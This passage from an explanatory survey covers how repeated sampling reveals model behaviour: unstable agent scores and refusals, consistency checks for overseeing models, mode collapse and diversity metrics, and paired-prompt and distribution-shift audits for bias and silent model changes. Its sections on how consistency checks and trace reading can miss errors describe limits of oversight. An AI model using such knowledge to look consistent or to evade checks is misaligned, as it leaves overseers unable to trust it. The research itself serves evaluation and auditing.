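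Inconsistent agents also make leaderboards less reliable. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) ran six coding agents ten times each on the same benchmark. Each agent's score varied by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points between runs, which is enough to hide a small improvement or make one appear where there is none.

Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) ran the broadest study of agent consistency, *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*. They ran 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026 five times on each task in two benchmarks, at temperature zero where the service allowed it. A task's outcome consistency is (2p̂ − 1)², where p̂ is the share of its runs that succeeded. Five successes or five failures score 1, a four–one split scores 0.36, and a three–two split scores 0.04.

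Accuracy rose steadily over the two years, but overall reliability, which also includes robustness and how well agents predict their own failures, improved only slightly. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that larger models have more ways to solve a task and so vary more from run to run.

GPT-4o reworded each task five times. Many models did worse on the rewordings, although they handled simulated technical faults well. The wording score compares average accuracy before and after rewording, so it can understate inconsistency. If a model starts failing ten tasks and succeeding on ten others, the score doesn't change.

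Outcome consistency is designed not to depend on how accurate the agent is. On Princeton's *Benchmark* page for GAIA, a test of general assistants, an agent with 12.9 percent accuracy and another with 79.2 percent both have an outcome consistency of 0.84.

### Refusals and legal verdicts that flip

Refusals can flip within a handful of draws, long before the thousands that it takes to find the rarest harmful replies. Larsen (2025), in *The Instability of Safety*, sent 876 harmful requests to four open models with 7 to 12 billion parameters. Each model answered every request five times at each of four temperatures. A judge model labelled each reply as a refusal, partial help or full compliance. These are the shares of requests on which the five labels weren't all the same:

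| Temperature | Gemma 3 12B | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 3 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.9% | 5.1% | 12.0% | 9.2% |
| 0.3 | 9.9% | 12.7% | 17.6% | 15.4% |
| 0.7 | 11.3% | 17.2% | 18.6% | 20.1% |
| 1.0 | 12.6% | 23.6% | 18.4% | 22.8% |

Larsen found that the judge alone caused at least 9 of Qwen 2.5's 81 flips at temperature zero. A change from refusal to partial help also counts as a flip, so the table doesn't show how often a model went from refusing to fully complying. Requests for copyrighted text were by far the least stable. For 89 percent of them, fewer than four-fifths of the replies had the same label. None of the 15 requests about self-harm were that unstable. Larsen attributes this to models being less consistent when it is unclear whether a request is harmful at all. If so, clearer rules about those requests may help more than stronger training to refuse.

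In *LLMs Provide Unstable Answers to Legal Questions*, Blair-Stanek and Van Durme (2025) used a model to summarise 500 US appeals cases on which the judges had split, including the best arguments for both sides. They then asked three models from 2024 which side should win, 20 times per case at temperature zero. Claude 3.5 gave conflicting answers on 10.6 percent of the cases, GPT-4o on 43.0 percent and Gemini 1.5 on 50.4 percent. A legal expert read pairs of conflicting answers and found no unsound analysis in any of them, only differences in the weight given to the same arguments.

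The three models were mostly unstable on different cases. All three were unstable on 24 cases, compared with about 12 expected if their instability had been unrelated. A case on which one model is unstable is therefore not necessarily hard for another.

### One line of reasoning among many

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and overseers read this reasoning trace to find out why a model made a decision. But the trace is itself a random draw, and another draw might reach the same decision for different stated reasons. *Thought Branches* (2025) therefore argues that interpreting a model's reasoning requires resampling, and it uses repeated resampling to measure how resilient individual sentences are.

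Suppose a model's trace contains the sentence "the applicant changed jobs recently" and ends by rejecting a loan. To find out whether the sentence mattered, a tester can cut the trace just before it and sample many new continuations. Some will start with the job change and others with a different point. If the model rejects the loan in 70 percent of the continuations that start with the job change and 68 percent of the others, the sentence made little difference, however convincing it looked in the original trace.

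The model may also bring up the job change later in the trace, in which case removing the sentence once would have little effect even if the idea behind it was decisive. The tester can resample at each point where the idea returns until it stops coming back, and then check whether the decision has changed. An idea that keeps returning is resilient. Repeated resampling takes many more samples than reading a single trace, so it suits investigating a few important decisions better than routine monitoring.

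### Finding errors without knowing the answer

*Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr, 2023) proposed consistency as a way to oversee models that know more than their overseers. A person may be unable to say which answers are right but still know how the right answers must be related. If the model's answers violate that relation, at least one of them is wrong.

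Fluri and colleagues' clearest example is chess. In positions without pawns or castling, rotating or mirroring the board can't change who is winning. They generated 200,000 such positions and compared how Leela Chess Zero, a superhuman chess program, rated each one and its rotated and mirrored versions. On a scale from −1 (certain loss) to 1 (certain win), the ratings differed by more than 0.25 for 0.6 percent of the positions. A beginner can see that such a difference is a mistake without knowing which rating is better.

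They also checked GPT-4's forecasts. The probabilities of an event and its opposite should add up to 1, but GPT-4's totals were off by more than 0.2 on 11 percent of the questions. When the researchers reworded questions, its forecasts differed by more than 0.2 on 12.5 percent of them. The researchers then asked the same questions four times without rewording them, and found that random variation between draws explained less than a fifth of these large differences.

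Violations also give a minimum error rate. If the two answers contradict each other in a share v of pairs, at least v/2 of all the answers are wrong. *LGMT* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested six models on pairs of logic problems that must have the same answer. For example, one rewriting rule turns "all birds can fly" into "anything that cannot fly is not a bird". The tests exposed many errors that scoring each answer separately had missed. An audit of a sample of the reported contradictions suggested that few were false alarms, such as rewrites that had changed the meaning.

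When a model contradicts itself, the contradiction doesn't show which answer to trust. *Can LLMs Follow Medical Expert Logic?* (2026) had models judge whether flaws in medical trials might have biased the results. Each model gave a verdict directly and also answered a series of detailed questions, from which the researchers derived a second verdict by fixed rules. In one area of assessment, GPT-5.1's direct verdict was correct in 183 of the 201 cases where exactly one of the two verdicts was right. In another area, the derived verdict was correct in 196 of 287 such cases.

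Agreement can still help an overseer decide which cases need a person. *On-premise medical AI agents for reliable clinical decision-making* describes a system that diagnoses each case several times and accepts the diagnosis only if the runs are similar enough. With three runs per case, it accepted 51.7 percent of cases, and 97.5 percent of those diagnoses were right. With ten runs, it accepted 46.3 percent, and 99.6 percent were right. It accepted seven wrong diagnoses with three runs and one with ten. More runs won't reliably catch errors like the remaining one, which the model makes in nearly the same way each time.

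### Consistent errors, hidden doubt and open questions

Consistency checks can't catch an error that the model repeats every time. *Logical Consistency Between Disagreeing Experts and Its Role in AI Safety* (2025) states that logic alone can never detect when judges who agree are wrong. In the legal study, Claude 3.5 was far more stable than GPT-4o but sided with the real court about as often, 52.9 percent of the time compared with 53.9 percent for GPT-4o.

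Checking many different relations makes it harder for a model to be consistent without being right. *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues, 2024) checks ten relations and measures violations by the profit a gambler could be sure of making. If a model gives each of two rival candidates a 60 percent chance of winning, the gambler can sell it a bet on each for 60 cents that pays $1 if that candidate wins. The gambler collects $1.20 and pays out at most $1.

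On one set of questions, the correlation across models between consistency violations and forecasting error was 0.92 for the best check, which concerned conditional probabilities. On another set, it was −0.36 for the check on opposites, so the more consistent models tended to forecast worse. Even the high correlation doesn't show that an individual consistent forecast is accurate, because better models may be both more consistent and more accurate. A model that answers 50 percent to every question passes several of the checks but is useless as a forecaster.

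Training or prompting a model to be consistent can make consistency checks less informative. Suppose a model answers one question correctly 60 percent of the time and another 40 percent of the time, and each question has only one wrong answer that the model gives. Training that rewards agreement with the majority pushes the model towards always getting the first question right and the second wrong. Semantic entropy falls towards zero on both, and the overseer loses the warning that the model was unsure. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026), a survey, reports that rewards derived from a model's own outputs can reinforce its mistakes, and that some models improve early in such training and then become overconfident.

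Improving one kind of consistency doesn't necessarily improve others. When Fluri and colleagues told GPT-4 to consider each question together with its opposite, the rate of large violations on opposites fell from 10.9 to 2.9 percent, but the rate on rewordings rose from 12.5 to 17.3 percent. Paleka and colleagues adjusted a model's forecasts to satisfy particular checks and found no reliable gain in accuracy or on other checks. An overseer can guard against this by keeping some checks out of training. Paleka and colleagues also suggest having an adversary look for new checks that the model will fail.

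Some questions have more than one good answer. Rabanser and colleagues accept that a brainstorming tool should produce different ideas each time, and they advise leaving consistency out of its score. *Caveat Lector* (2024) points out that when a legal question allows several approaches, more than one answer may be viable. The minimum error rates above don't apply to such questions, because they assume that contradictory answers can't both be right.

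Inconsistent decisions can be unfair even when each one is defensible. Rabanser and colleagues give the example of an airline agent that approves three of five identical refund requests and denies the rest. Customers with the same claim would be treated differently by chance. If the agent makes the decision, it should apply one rule to all of them. If it advises a person who will decide, it can be consistent without hiding the doubt by saying every time that the case is close and giving the arguments on both sides.

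## Diversity and mode collapse

Diversity is the extent to which outputs differ in ways that matter to the user, whether they come from one model or several models given the same prompt. An airline agent should treat identical refund requests alike, but a novelist who asks a model for twenty plots gains little from twenty versions of the same one. Mode collapse occurs when a model's outputs are more concentrated than the task calls for, so testers need a target to compare the model with to detect it.

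Skobelev, Fithian and Han (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs*, express the comparison as a ratio of collision probabilities. A collision is a pair of independent draws that turn out the same. If t(y) is the probability of output y in the target distribution, the ratio is

R = Σ p(y)² / Σ t(y)²

An R above 1 means the model is too uniform, and an R below 1 means it is too varied. If the target gives two answers 60 and 40 percent of the time and the model gives them 92 and 8 percent of the time, the collision probability is 0.52 for the target and 0.85 for the model, so R is 1.64. R does not depend on which answers are common, so a model that gave the same two answers 40 and 60 percent of the time would still get a perfect score of 1.

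### Measuring the variety of four replies

Take four replies to "Write a metaphor about time":

1. Time is a river.
2. Time is a river.
3. Time flows like water.
4. Time is a thief.

Most readers would find two ideas here, flowing water and theft. The common measures give these scores:

| Measure | Score | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Distinct word pairs | 0.58 | paraphrases count as new |
| Self-BLEU, word pairs only | 0.67 | paraphrases count as new |
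| Embedding diversity | 0.15 | different ideas on one topic look alike |
| Vendi score | 1.4 | whatever its similarity measure misses |
| Different answers | 2 | how common each answer is |

The first score is the number of different word pairs divided by the total number of pairs, here 7/12. Reply 3 adds three new pairs but no new idea, while reply 4 has the only other idea and adds just one new pair. Self-BLEU measures how many of each reply's word sequences also appear in the other replies, so a high score means repetition. The full version uses sequences of up to four words. With pairs alone, the four replies score 1, 1, 0 and 2/3, so reply 3, the paraphrase, appears entirely original and reply 4, about the thief, appears mostly copied.

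Embedding diversity uses a model that turns each text into a list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The diversity score is 1 minus the average similarity over all pairs of texts. The score in the table is based on assumed similarities of 1 between the water replies and 0.7 between each of them and the thief reply. The 0.7 is realistic, since Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, found that replies to the same prompt with different ideas had a median similarity of 0.70 to 0.72. Four completely different metaphors would therefore score only about 0.3.

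The Vendi score estimates the effective number of different replies. It divides the table of pairwise similarities by the number of replies, finds the eigenvalues of the result, and raises e to the power of their entropy. With the similarities above, the eigenvalues are 0.89, 0.11, 0 and 0, which gives a score of 1.4. If the similarity between water and theft were 0 instead of 0.7, the score would be 1.75.

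*NoveltyBench* (2025) counts different answers directly. Two replies count as different if a user who has seen one would benefit from seeing the other. *Creative Preference Optimization* (2025) explains that people labelled 1,100 pairs of replies by this rule, and that the benchmark groups a model's replies with a classifier trained on those labels. The benchmark draws ten replies per prompt, according to *Thinking Outside the (Gray) Box* (2025), and gives a repeated answer no credit for quality. This is closer to what users want, but the classifier makes mistakes, and Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *No Single Best Model for Diversity*, put its agreement with human labels at 79 percent. The count also hides imbalance, because a model that gives one answer nine times and another once gets the same count as a model that gives each five times.

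### How ratings of single replies favour the familiar

A KL penalty preserves the ratio between two answers that earn equal rewards, but raters may not reward equally good answers equally. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, argue that people prefer text that is familiar and easy to process, and that this typicality bias drives mode collapse. They model the reward as

s(y) = u(y) + α · log p₀(y)

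where u(y) is the reply's true quality, p₀(y) is its probability under the starting model, and α is the strength of the bias. Putting this reward into the formula for the KL-regularised optimum gives

p*(y) ∝ p₀(y) · exp(u(y)/β) · exp((α/β) · log p₀(y)) = p₀(y)^(1 + α/β) · exp(u(y)/β)

For equally good replies, training therefore raises the starting probabilities to the power 1 + α/β and rescales them to add up to 1. If α is five times β, the exponent is 6. Two answers that start at 60 and 40 percent then have weights of 0.6⁶ = 0.0467 and 0.4⁶ = 0.0041, so they end up at 92 and 8 percent. The effect is stronger with more answers. If one joke starts at 20 percent and eight others start at 10 percent each, the first joke ends up at 89 percent.

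Zhang and colleagues give an example in which a model wrote three continuations of the words "Without a goodbye". Each is an acceptable story opening on its own, but in all three a woman named Elara vanishes and leaves a cold side of the bed.

To measure the bias, Zhang and colleagues used HelpSteer, a dataset in which people rated replies separately for correctness and overall helpfulness. They compared 6,874 pairs of replies that answered the same prompt and had the same correctness rating, and found that people tended to rate the more probable reply as more helpful. The estimate of α was 0.57 using probabilities from one base model and 0.65 using those from another, each with an uncertainty of 0.07.

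This is good evidence that raters favour probable text, but weaker evidence that they are wrong to do so. Two equally correct replies can differ in clarity, and clearer writing may also be more probable. The estimates also don't predict the size of the collapse, because they use the average log-probability per token, while the formula uses the log-probability of the whole reply, which can be hundreds of times larger in magnitude for a long text.

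### Where in training diversity falls

Zhang and colleagues also followed one 70-billion-parameter model, Tulu 3, through its training. They had it continue poems and measured embedding diversity:

| Stage | Diversity |
|---|---|
| Base model | 45.4% |
| After training on example replies | 20.8% |
| After preference training | 10.8% |

Each stage removed about half of the remaining diversity. Preference training reduced diversity, but the larger drop in percentage points came before any preference data was used.

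Other models show different patterns. Skobelev and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Kirk and colleagues, which found that RLHF made summaries less varied but didn't meaningfully change the variety of responses to general instructions. They also cite Karouzos and colleagues (2026), who found that some model families lose most of their diversity while learning from examples and others during preference training.

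Murthy, Ullman and Hu (2024), in *One fish, two fish, but not the whole sea*, compared five pairs of small open models in which only one model of each pair had preference training. The models chose colours to go with words and judged which concepts were most alike. The preference-trained models were generally less diverse, and no model was as diverse as people. In four of the five pairs, the preferences came from AI models rather than people, so human taste can't have directly caused the lower diversity in those pairs. The AI judges may still have learned that taste from human text.

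A model's outputs sometimes lack diversity because of the examples it was trained on. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (Mozo Quesada, Gálvez Rojas and López Valverde, 2026) reports that Hamilton and Mimno traced one open model's tendency to write lighthouse stories with a character named Elias to 3,053 stories in its post-training data. Preference training probably reduces diversity in many models, but a developer who changed only the preference data could leave much of the problem in place.

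### Asking for several answers at once

Zhang and colleagues propose a remedy called verbalized sampling, which needs no training. The user asks for, say, five replies together with their probabilities. The researchers reason that a collapsed model gives its most typical joke when asked for one, but if asked for a distribution, it gives its most typical distribution, which should resemble the variety in its original training text.

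In creative writing, this raised embedding diversity to between 1.6 and 2.1 times the level of ordinary prompting. On the Tulu model it kept diversity at around 30 percent after preference training, about two-thirds of the base model's level. People also noticed the difference. In a study with 30 raters per task, the average dissimilarity of two outputs, from 1 (very similar) to 4 (very dissimilar), was:

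| Task | One at a time | List of five | Five with probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poems | 1.90 | 2.07 | 2.39 |
| Stories | 2.74 | 2.76 | 3.06 |
| Jokes | 1.83 | 2.93 | 3.01 |

Nearly all of the gain for jokes came from asking for a list, while most of the gain for poems and stories came from adding the probabilities.

Liu and colleagues tested prompts for lists of answers without probabilities. They measured coverage, the total quality of the different answers in a set as a share of the best possible total for a set of that size. On real user requests, the best single model's coverage was 18.5 percent with a prompt for one answer, 19.7 percent with a prompt for two, and 23.8 percent with a prompt to list all possible answers. Some of the benefit of verbalized sampling may therefore come from letting the model see its earlier answers while it writes the next one.

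Asking a model for a list of answers has drawbacks. Liu and colleagues found that answers late in a long list were worse on average, and that asking for one answer at a time gave better individual answers. A varied list also doesn't guarantee variety between users, because a thousand people who each ask for five jokes could all get the same five. Zhang and colleagues accounted for this by pooling six lists of five when they calculated embedding diversity.

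### Sameness between models

In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) tested how much variety users could gain by asking several models instead of one. They collected about 26,000 open-ended requests from ChatGPT conversations, chose 100, and sampled 50 replies to each from every model. In 79 percent of cases, one model's replies to a prompt had an average similarity above 0.8. Across pairs of different models, the average similarity ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. Two Qwen models wrote identical mottos for a self-help page, and DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o shared whole phrases in an advertisement for phone cases.

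These numbers are hard to interpret without a baseline. Jiang and colleagues compared them with the similarity of replies to unrelated prompts, which is only 0.1 to 0.2, but they note that this just gives a sense of scale. Schaeffer and colleagues proposed a stricter baseline, using pairs of replies that answer the same prompt with different ideas. Between 20 and 32 percent of those pairs have a similarity above 0.8, depending on how the researchers separate the ideas, compared with 61 percent of ordinary same-prompt pairs in one of the Hivemind experiments. So some of the convergence is real, but much of the similarity comes from answering the same question.

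The best-known example in the Hivemind paper is a plot of metaphors about time from 25 models, in which the replies form two groups, "time is a river" and "time is a weaver". When Schaeffer and colleagues labelled 2,150 such replies from 43 of the original study's models, 90.2 percent used the river, only 3.3 percent used weaving, and many rarer metaphors made up the rest. By this count, one metaphor dominates instead of two, so the replies look even more concentrated than in the plot. Time was also one of the least varied of the twelve topics they tested, so metaphors about other topics may be less repetitive.

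In the same critique, the most common idea made up 48 percent of the replies that the labelling model could classify, but about 35 percent when the prompt asked for a poet's startling imagery or for an unusual choice. The effective number of ideas rose only from 3.3 to 4.0, which could be chance, so these prompts did not clearly add new ideas.

Combining models has a similarly modest effect. On 1,000 real user requests, the best of the 18 open models that Liu and colleagues tested had 23.8 percent coverage, and splitting the same number of answers between the two best models raised this to 25.6 percent. Picking the best model for each request would have reached 33.0 percent, but that requires knowing in advance which model will do best.

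Jiang and colleagues also asked whether automatic judges recognise equally good alternatives. They collected 31,250 human judgements, with 25 people rating each reply or comparing each pair. People often disagreed about which of two replies was better. Scores from reward models and judge models correlated less with the average human rating when the replies were of similar quality or when people disagreed. Part of that drop is inevitable, since any judge's scores correlate less with human ratings when the replies differ little in quality. The drop still matters because training can magnify small gaps in reward.

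### The same names in story after story

Models can also repeat themselves across different prompts, which testing one prompt at a time would not reveal. Mozo Quesada and colleagues studied character names in 44,782 stories by 20 models in four languages. With ordinary prompting, two characters picked at random from the same batch of stories shared a name 7.3 percent of the time. The rate would be about the same if the model drew every name at random from a list of 14 equally likely names.

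Banning the most overused names led the models to overuse different ones, and the share of names that appear in official registries of real people fell by more than half. A judge with a fixed list of clichés would have reported success, because the old names were gone. The researchers noticed the shift because they measured how often any name was repeated.

The study's own method has the model write each story with placeholders and then propose five sets of names with probabilities. A program counts the names used in earlier stories, makes frequent ones less likely to be chosen, and fills in the chosen set. This cut the collision rate to 0.4 percent, a reduction of about 95 percent. The placeholders and proposals alone reduced the rate by 89 percent, so most of the improvement came from giving the model a separate chance to consider alternatives. The study didn't measure whether the plots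 became more varied, so stories with different names may still have the same plot.

### Better stories that are more alike

When a model's outputs are similar to each other, what people write with its help can become more similar too. In *Generative AI enhances individual creativity but reduces the collective diversity*, Doshi and Hauser (2024) asked 293 people to write eight-sentence stories. Some worked alone, some could request one story idea from GPT-4, and some could request up to five. Another 600 people then rated the stories without knowing which writers had help.

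Access to five AI ideas raised stories' novelty ratings by 8.1 percent and their usefulness ratings, which included how publishable the story was, by 9.0 percent. The writers who scored lowest on a word-association test of creativity gained the most. But stories by writers with access to AI ideas were closer to the average story in their group. Similarity rose by 0.87 points on a 100-point scale with one idea and by 0.72 with five, which are small shifts equal to 10.7 and 8.9 percent of the range among the unaided stories.

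Raters found the individual stories more novel, while the set became less varied. Both can be true because a rater compares a story with what they have read before, not with the other stories in the experiment. The writers received only short ideas and wrote the stories themselves, so the experiment provides little evidence about texts that a model writes from start to finish.

### Too much variety, and the limits of temperature

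Models can also be too varied. Skobelev and colleagues compared the outputs of four small models with real answers to three large social surveys and with human solutions to programming problems. On the surveys, three of the four models had median collision ratios between 1.6 and 2.9, so their answers were too uniform. On the programming problems, the ratios ranged from 0.74 to 1.64, so at least one model wrote more varied programs than people do.

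Training on more human answers moved the ratios towards 1 from both directions. The researchers also prove that the gap between the two collision probabilities can't exceed the square root of the KL divergence from the target to the model. For example, a divergence of 0.01 limits the gap to 0.1. Imitating a large enough sample of the target therefore doesn't have to cause collapse. This is compatible with the evidence against preference training, which optimizes for high rewards rather than for matching a sample.

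Raising the temperature can make a model's outputs less uniform, but it also makes nonsense more likely. An exponent of 6 has the same effect on a one-token answer as a temperature of 1/6, so a temperature of 6 turns the 92/8 split back into 60/40 if there are no other tokens. But if the vocabulary also contained 1,000 nonsense tokens with a combined probability of one in a million, those tokens would make up about 95 percent of the draws at that temperature.

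Banayeeanzade, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Sampling More, Getting Less*, argue that this kind of miscalibration is the main bottleneck for diversity. In the 14 models they studied, a few valid tokens have most of the probability, and the other valid tokens are scattered among invalid ones. Raising the temperature makes these other valid tokens more likely, but also the invalid ones. Cutting off unlikely tokens removes both, and the loss of valid continuations compounds as the text grows. If a cut-off keeps 80 percent of the valid continuations at each of ten steps, about 11 percent of the valid ten-step sequences remain reachable.

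The researchers tested whether a token was valid by adding it to the text, letting the model finish greedily, and having a judge model assess the result. This method treats a token as invalid if its greedy ending is bad, even when a good ending exists, but they report that sampling the endings gave similar results. Larger models did only slightly better. The argument explains why changing the decoder often fails, but not what in training caused the poor calibration. Typicality bias could be one cause, because it concentrates probability in this way.

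### Choosing the target

Low diversity is right for some requests. A sum has one answer, and *Generative Monoculture in Large Language Models* notes that models' tendency to converge can help with code, where they produce efficient solutions more often. The same paper considers convergence harmful when users need a range of opinions.

When many answers are valid, the right spread of answers depends on the purpose. If a user asks for a random US state, each of the 50 should come up 2 percent of the time. If a researcher wants to simulate where Americans live, California should come up about 12 percent of the time. Banayeeanzade and colleagues treat all valid answers as equally desirable, which suits the user's request. Zhang and colleagues compare models' answers with how often each state appears in web text, which may not suit either purpose.

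Simulated surveys must also reflect that real people differ from one another, while each person is fairly stable. Murthy and colleagues therefore asked every simulated person for two colours per word and compared the variation within individuals to the variation between them. A model could match the overall spread of human answers by having every simulated person answer at random, without simulating people with different views.

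For creative work, human variety is a natural reference point but not necessarily the goal. People have compared time to a river since antiquity, so a model that seems to overuse the metaphor may be using it as often as people do. Checking this requires a sample of human answers, which are getting harder to collect. Schaeffer and colleagues sought answers from online workers, but suspected that language models had written most of the submissions and left them out of their analysis.

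## Bias and drift spread over many acceptable outputs

A model's outputs can be varied and individually acceptable but still lean one way overall. Suppose a model screens job applicants, many of them borderline cases where either an invitation or a rejection is defensible. If it invites 52 percent of the borderline applicants with one kind of name and 48 percent of those with another, the four-point difference is wrong even though no single decision is. A judge could read 10,000 outputs one at a time and have no reason to object to any of them. Rare harm is different because one bad output proves the problem, and the difficulty is finding it.

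The defect may be a bias, where outputs differ between groups of people or points of view that the model should treat alike, or a drift, where a feature becomes more or less common from one version of a model to the next. To find either defect from a judge's marks on single outputs, someone must sort the marks by group or version and compare the averages.

### Paired-prompt audits

In a paired-prompt audit, the tester sends a model two prompts that are identical except for a name or some other sign of group membership. Economists developed the method by sending employers fictitious résumés. Gao, Jiang and Yan applied it to 14 language models in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (2026). Each model judged 24,024 pairs of applicants for real job postings, answering "yes" or "no" to whether each applicant should get a phone interview. Each pair had the same education and work history, but one applicant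 had a distinctively white name and the other a distinctively Black name.

Only pairs with different answers contribute to the gap. GPT-3.5-turbo, from 2023, invited only the white-named applicant in 953 pairs and only the Black-named one in 443, so the gap was

(953 − 443) / 24,024 = 2.12 percentage points

McNemar's test checks whether a split this uneven could be due to chance. Its statistic is (|953 − 443| − 1)² / (953 + 443), or about 186, and anything above 3.84 is significant at the 5 percent level.

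The number of pairs an audit needs depends on the gap Δ and on the share D of pairs with different answers. Each pair counts as 1, −1 or 0, with a variance of D − Δ². For an 80 percent chance of detecting the gap at the 5 percent level, the tester needs about

n = 7.85 · (D − Δ²) / Δ²

pairs, where 7.85 is (1.96 + 0.84)². With GPT-3.5-turbo's D of 5.8 percent, this gives:

| Gap | Pairs needed |
|---|---|
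| 2 points | 1,100 |
| 1 point | 4,600 |
| 0.5 points | 18,000 |
| 0.1 points | 456,000 |

If a model invites half of all applicants, comparing two unrelated groups would take about nine times as many applicants as comparing pairs.

None of the 13 models from 2024 or later significantly favoured white names. Nine significantly favoured Black names, by 0.4 to 3.0 points, although two of those results are no longer significant after correcting for testing 14 models. GPT-5.4-mini, from March 2026, favoured Black names by 0.14 points, which could be due to chance. The model could still be biased, because at a D of 5.8 percent, an audit of this size has an 80 percent chance of detecting a gap of about 0.44 points and would miss most smaller ones.

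The audit also used greedy decoding, which records only the more likely answer. If a model says yes to one applicant with probability 51 percent and to the other with 49 percent, greedy decoding turns a two-point difference into opposite answers. If the probabilities are 90 and 70 percent, it gives the same answer twice and hides a 20-point difference. Sampling would measure the gap correctly, but it would make pairs disagree by chance, so the tester would need more pairs or several samples per prompt.

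Some audits instead ask the model to choose between two applicants, so the order of the applicants matters. *Can AI Judge You?* (2026) cites an audit of hiring, lending and triage decisions in which ties and order preferences were comparable in size to the demographic effects. Testers can reduce the effect of order by presenting each pair both ways.

A gap that is small in a simple test may be larger in real use. In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) took prompts on which models showed little bias and added company names, descriptions of company culture, or an instruction to accept only the top 10 percent of candidates. Interview rates then differed by up to 12 percentage points between groups, always in favour of Black over white candidates and women over men. The models also became biased when the only clue to race was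 a college affiliation, so removing names wouldn't have been enough to prevent the bias.

### Replies to users with different names

Chatbot replies are harder to compare than yes-or-no decisions. OpenAI's *Evaluating fairness in ChatGPT* (2024) examines how ChatGPT's replies change with the user's name. The researchers generated replies to the same request for users with different names, such as John and Amanda. GPT-4o then judged whether the difference between two replies reflected a harmful stereotype, without being told which user had received which reply.

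Chance alone can make a pair of responses look stereotyped. Suppose a model suggests "nurse" or "doctor" as a career with equal probability, whatever the user's name. In 25 percent of pairs, Amanda will get "nurse" and John will get "doctor", and in another 25 percent the suggestions will be reversed. *First-Person Fairness in Chatbots* (2024) therefore subtracts the rate of reversed pairs from the rate of stereotyped ones, which gives zero for this model. The subtraction also cancels the judge's mistakes if they are equally common in both directions.

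The study found no difference in the quality of replies. Harmful stereotypes appeared in about 0.1 percent of cases overall, or about a million in every billion replies, and in up to about 1 percent in some domains on older models. Requests to write a story produced them most often. GPT-4o agreed with human raters more than 90 percent of the time on gender but less often on race, so the results on race are less certain. OpenAI notes that individual users are unlikely to notice such differences, but that the differences could still be harmful in aggregate.

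### Scoring political replies alone or in pairs

In late 2025 two developers published measurements of political bias that used different units of judgement. OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) scored replies one at a time. The test had about 500 questions, five on each of 100 topics, worded from different political perspectives. A grader model scored each reply from 0 to 1, where 1 means very biased. It looked for five faults, including presenting political opinions as the tested model's own and covering only one side. GPT-5 models scored about 30 percent lower than their predecessors, the worst of which scored 0.138.

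The overall score measures the amount of bias but not its direction. A model that leans left in half of its replies and right in the other half can get the same average as a model that always leans left. OpenAI also compared scores by the slant of the question, and found that strongly charged liberal questions reduced the objectivity of replies more than strongly charged conservative ones did. This compares groups of replies, although the grader scored each reply separately.

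OpenAI also estimated that less than 0.01 percent of all ChatGPT replies show signs of political bias. That rate is low partly because few conversations are political. If only one reply in 1,000 were about politics, a rate of 0.01 percent would mean that a tenth of the political replies were biased.

Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) had a grader compare a model's replies to two requests from opposite political sides, such as to argue for Democratic and for Republican healthcare policy. Three detailed paragraphs for one side and a few bullet points for the other would get a low score for even-handedness, although either reply might be acceptable on its own. Over 1,350 pairs of prompts, the scores were 97 percent for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 96 for Grok 4, 95 for Claude Opus 4.1, 94 for Claude Sonnet 4.5, 89 for GPT-5 and 66 for Llama 4. Some models ran with their usual system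 prompts (standing instructions from the developer) and others ran without, so small differences mean little. The grader was Claude Sonnet 4.5, but GPT-5 gave the same verdict on 92 percent of individual pairs.

### Tests for a change in the distribution

Testers use a paired-prompt audit to look for a difference they already have in mind. They can use a two-sample test to check more generally whether two sets of outputs could have come from the same distribution. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024) used one in *Model Equality Testing* to check whether companies that host Meta's Llama models were serving the versions Meta had released. For instance, a host may compress a model to save money without telling its users.

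Their test measures how similar outputs are within each set and between the two sets:

distance = similarity within A + similarity within B − 2 · similarity between A and B

Here each similarity is an average over pairs of outputs to the same prompt. Statisticians call this distance the maximum mean discrepancy, and the rule that scores the similarity of two outputs is the kernel. As an example, take an agent that chooses between two tools, and let the similarity be 1 for the same tool and 0 otherwise. If version A chooses each tool half the time and version B splits 80 to 20, the distance is

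0.50 + 0.68 − 2 · 0.50 = 0.18

With this kernel, the distance is the sum of the squared differences in each tool's share, here 0.3² + 0.3². *AgentProv* (2026) uses this version of the test to audit which tools agents choose.

For long replies, Gao, Liang and Guestrin count the positions at which two replies have the same token. To check whether the distance between two sets of outputs is larger than chance would produce, a tester can shuffle the outputs between the sets many times and recompute the distance after each shuffle. If fewer than 5 percent of the shuffles give a distance at least as large as the original, the difference is significant at the 5 percent level.

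With 25 prompts and an average of ten replies to each, the test had a median power, or detection rate, of 77.4 percent against compressed and watermarked models. It flagged 11 of 31 commercial services in the summer of 2024, and each audit cost less than a dollar. One service's version of Llama 3 8B was about as far from Meta's original as GPT-3.5-turbo was.

A model can also change while keeping its name, as *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations* (2026) emphasises. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) check for this by repeatedly sending the single letter "x" and recording the probabilities of the first token of the reply. On 290 slightly altered models, their method scored 0.915 at telling altered models from originals, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The test of Gao, Liang and Guestrin scored 0.670. Hourly checks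 for a year would cost 14 cents with their method and $146 with the other test. But only 23 percent of the services they could reach through one large gateway returned token probabilities, and a shift in those probabilities doesn't show whether anything important has changed.

*An Auditing Test To Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models* (Richter, He and colleagues, 2024) presents a test for a change in one chosen behaviour, such as toxicity. The test also solves the problem of false alarms building up over repeated checks. A regulator who runs an ordinary test every week at the 5 percent level has a 93 percent chance of at least one false alarm in a year.

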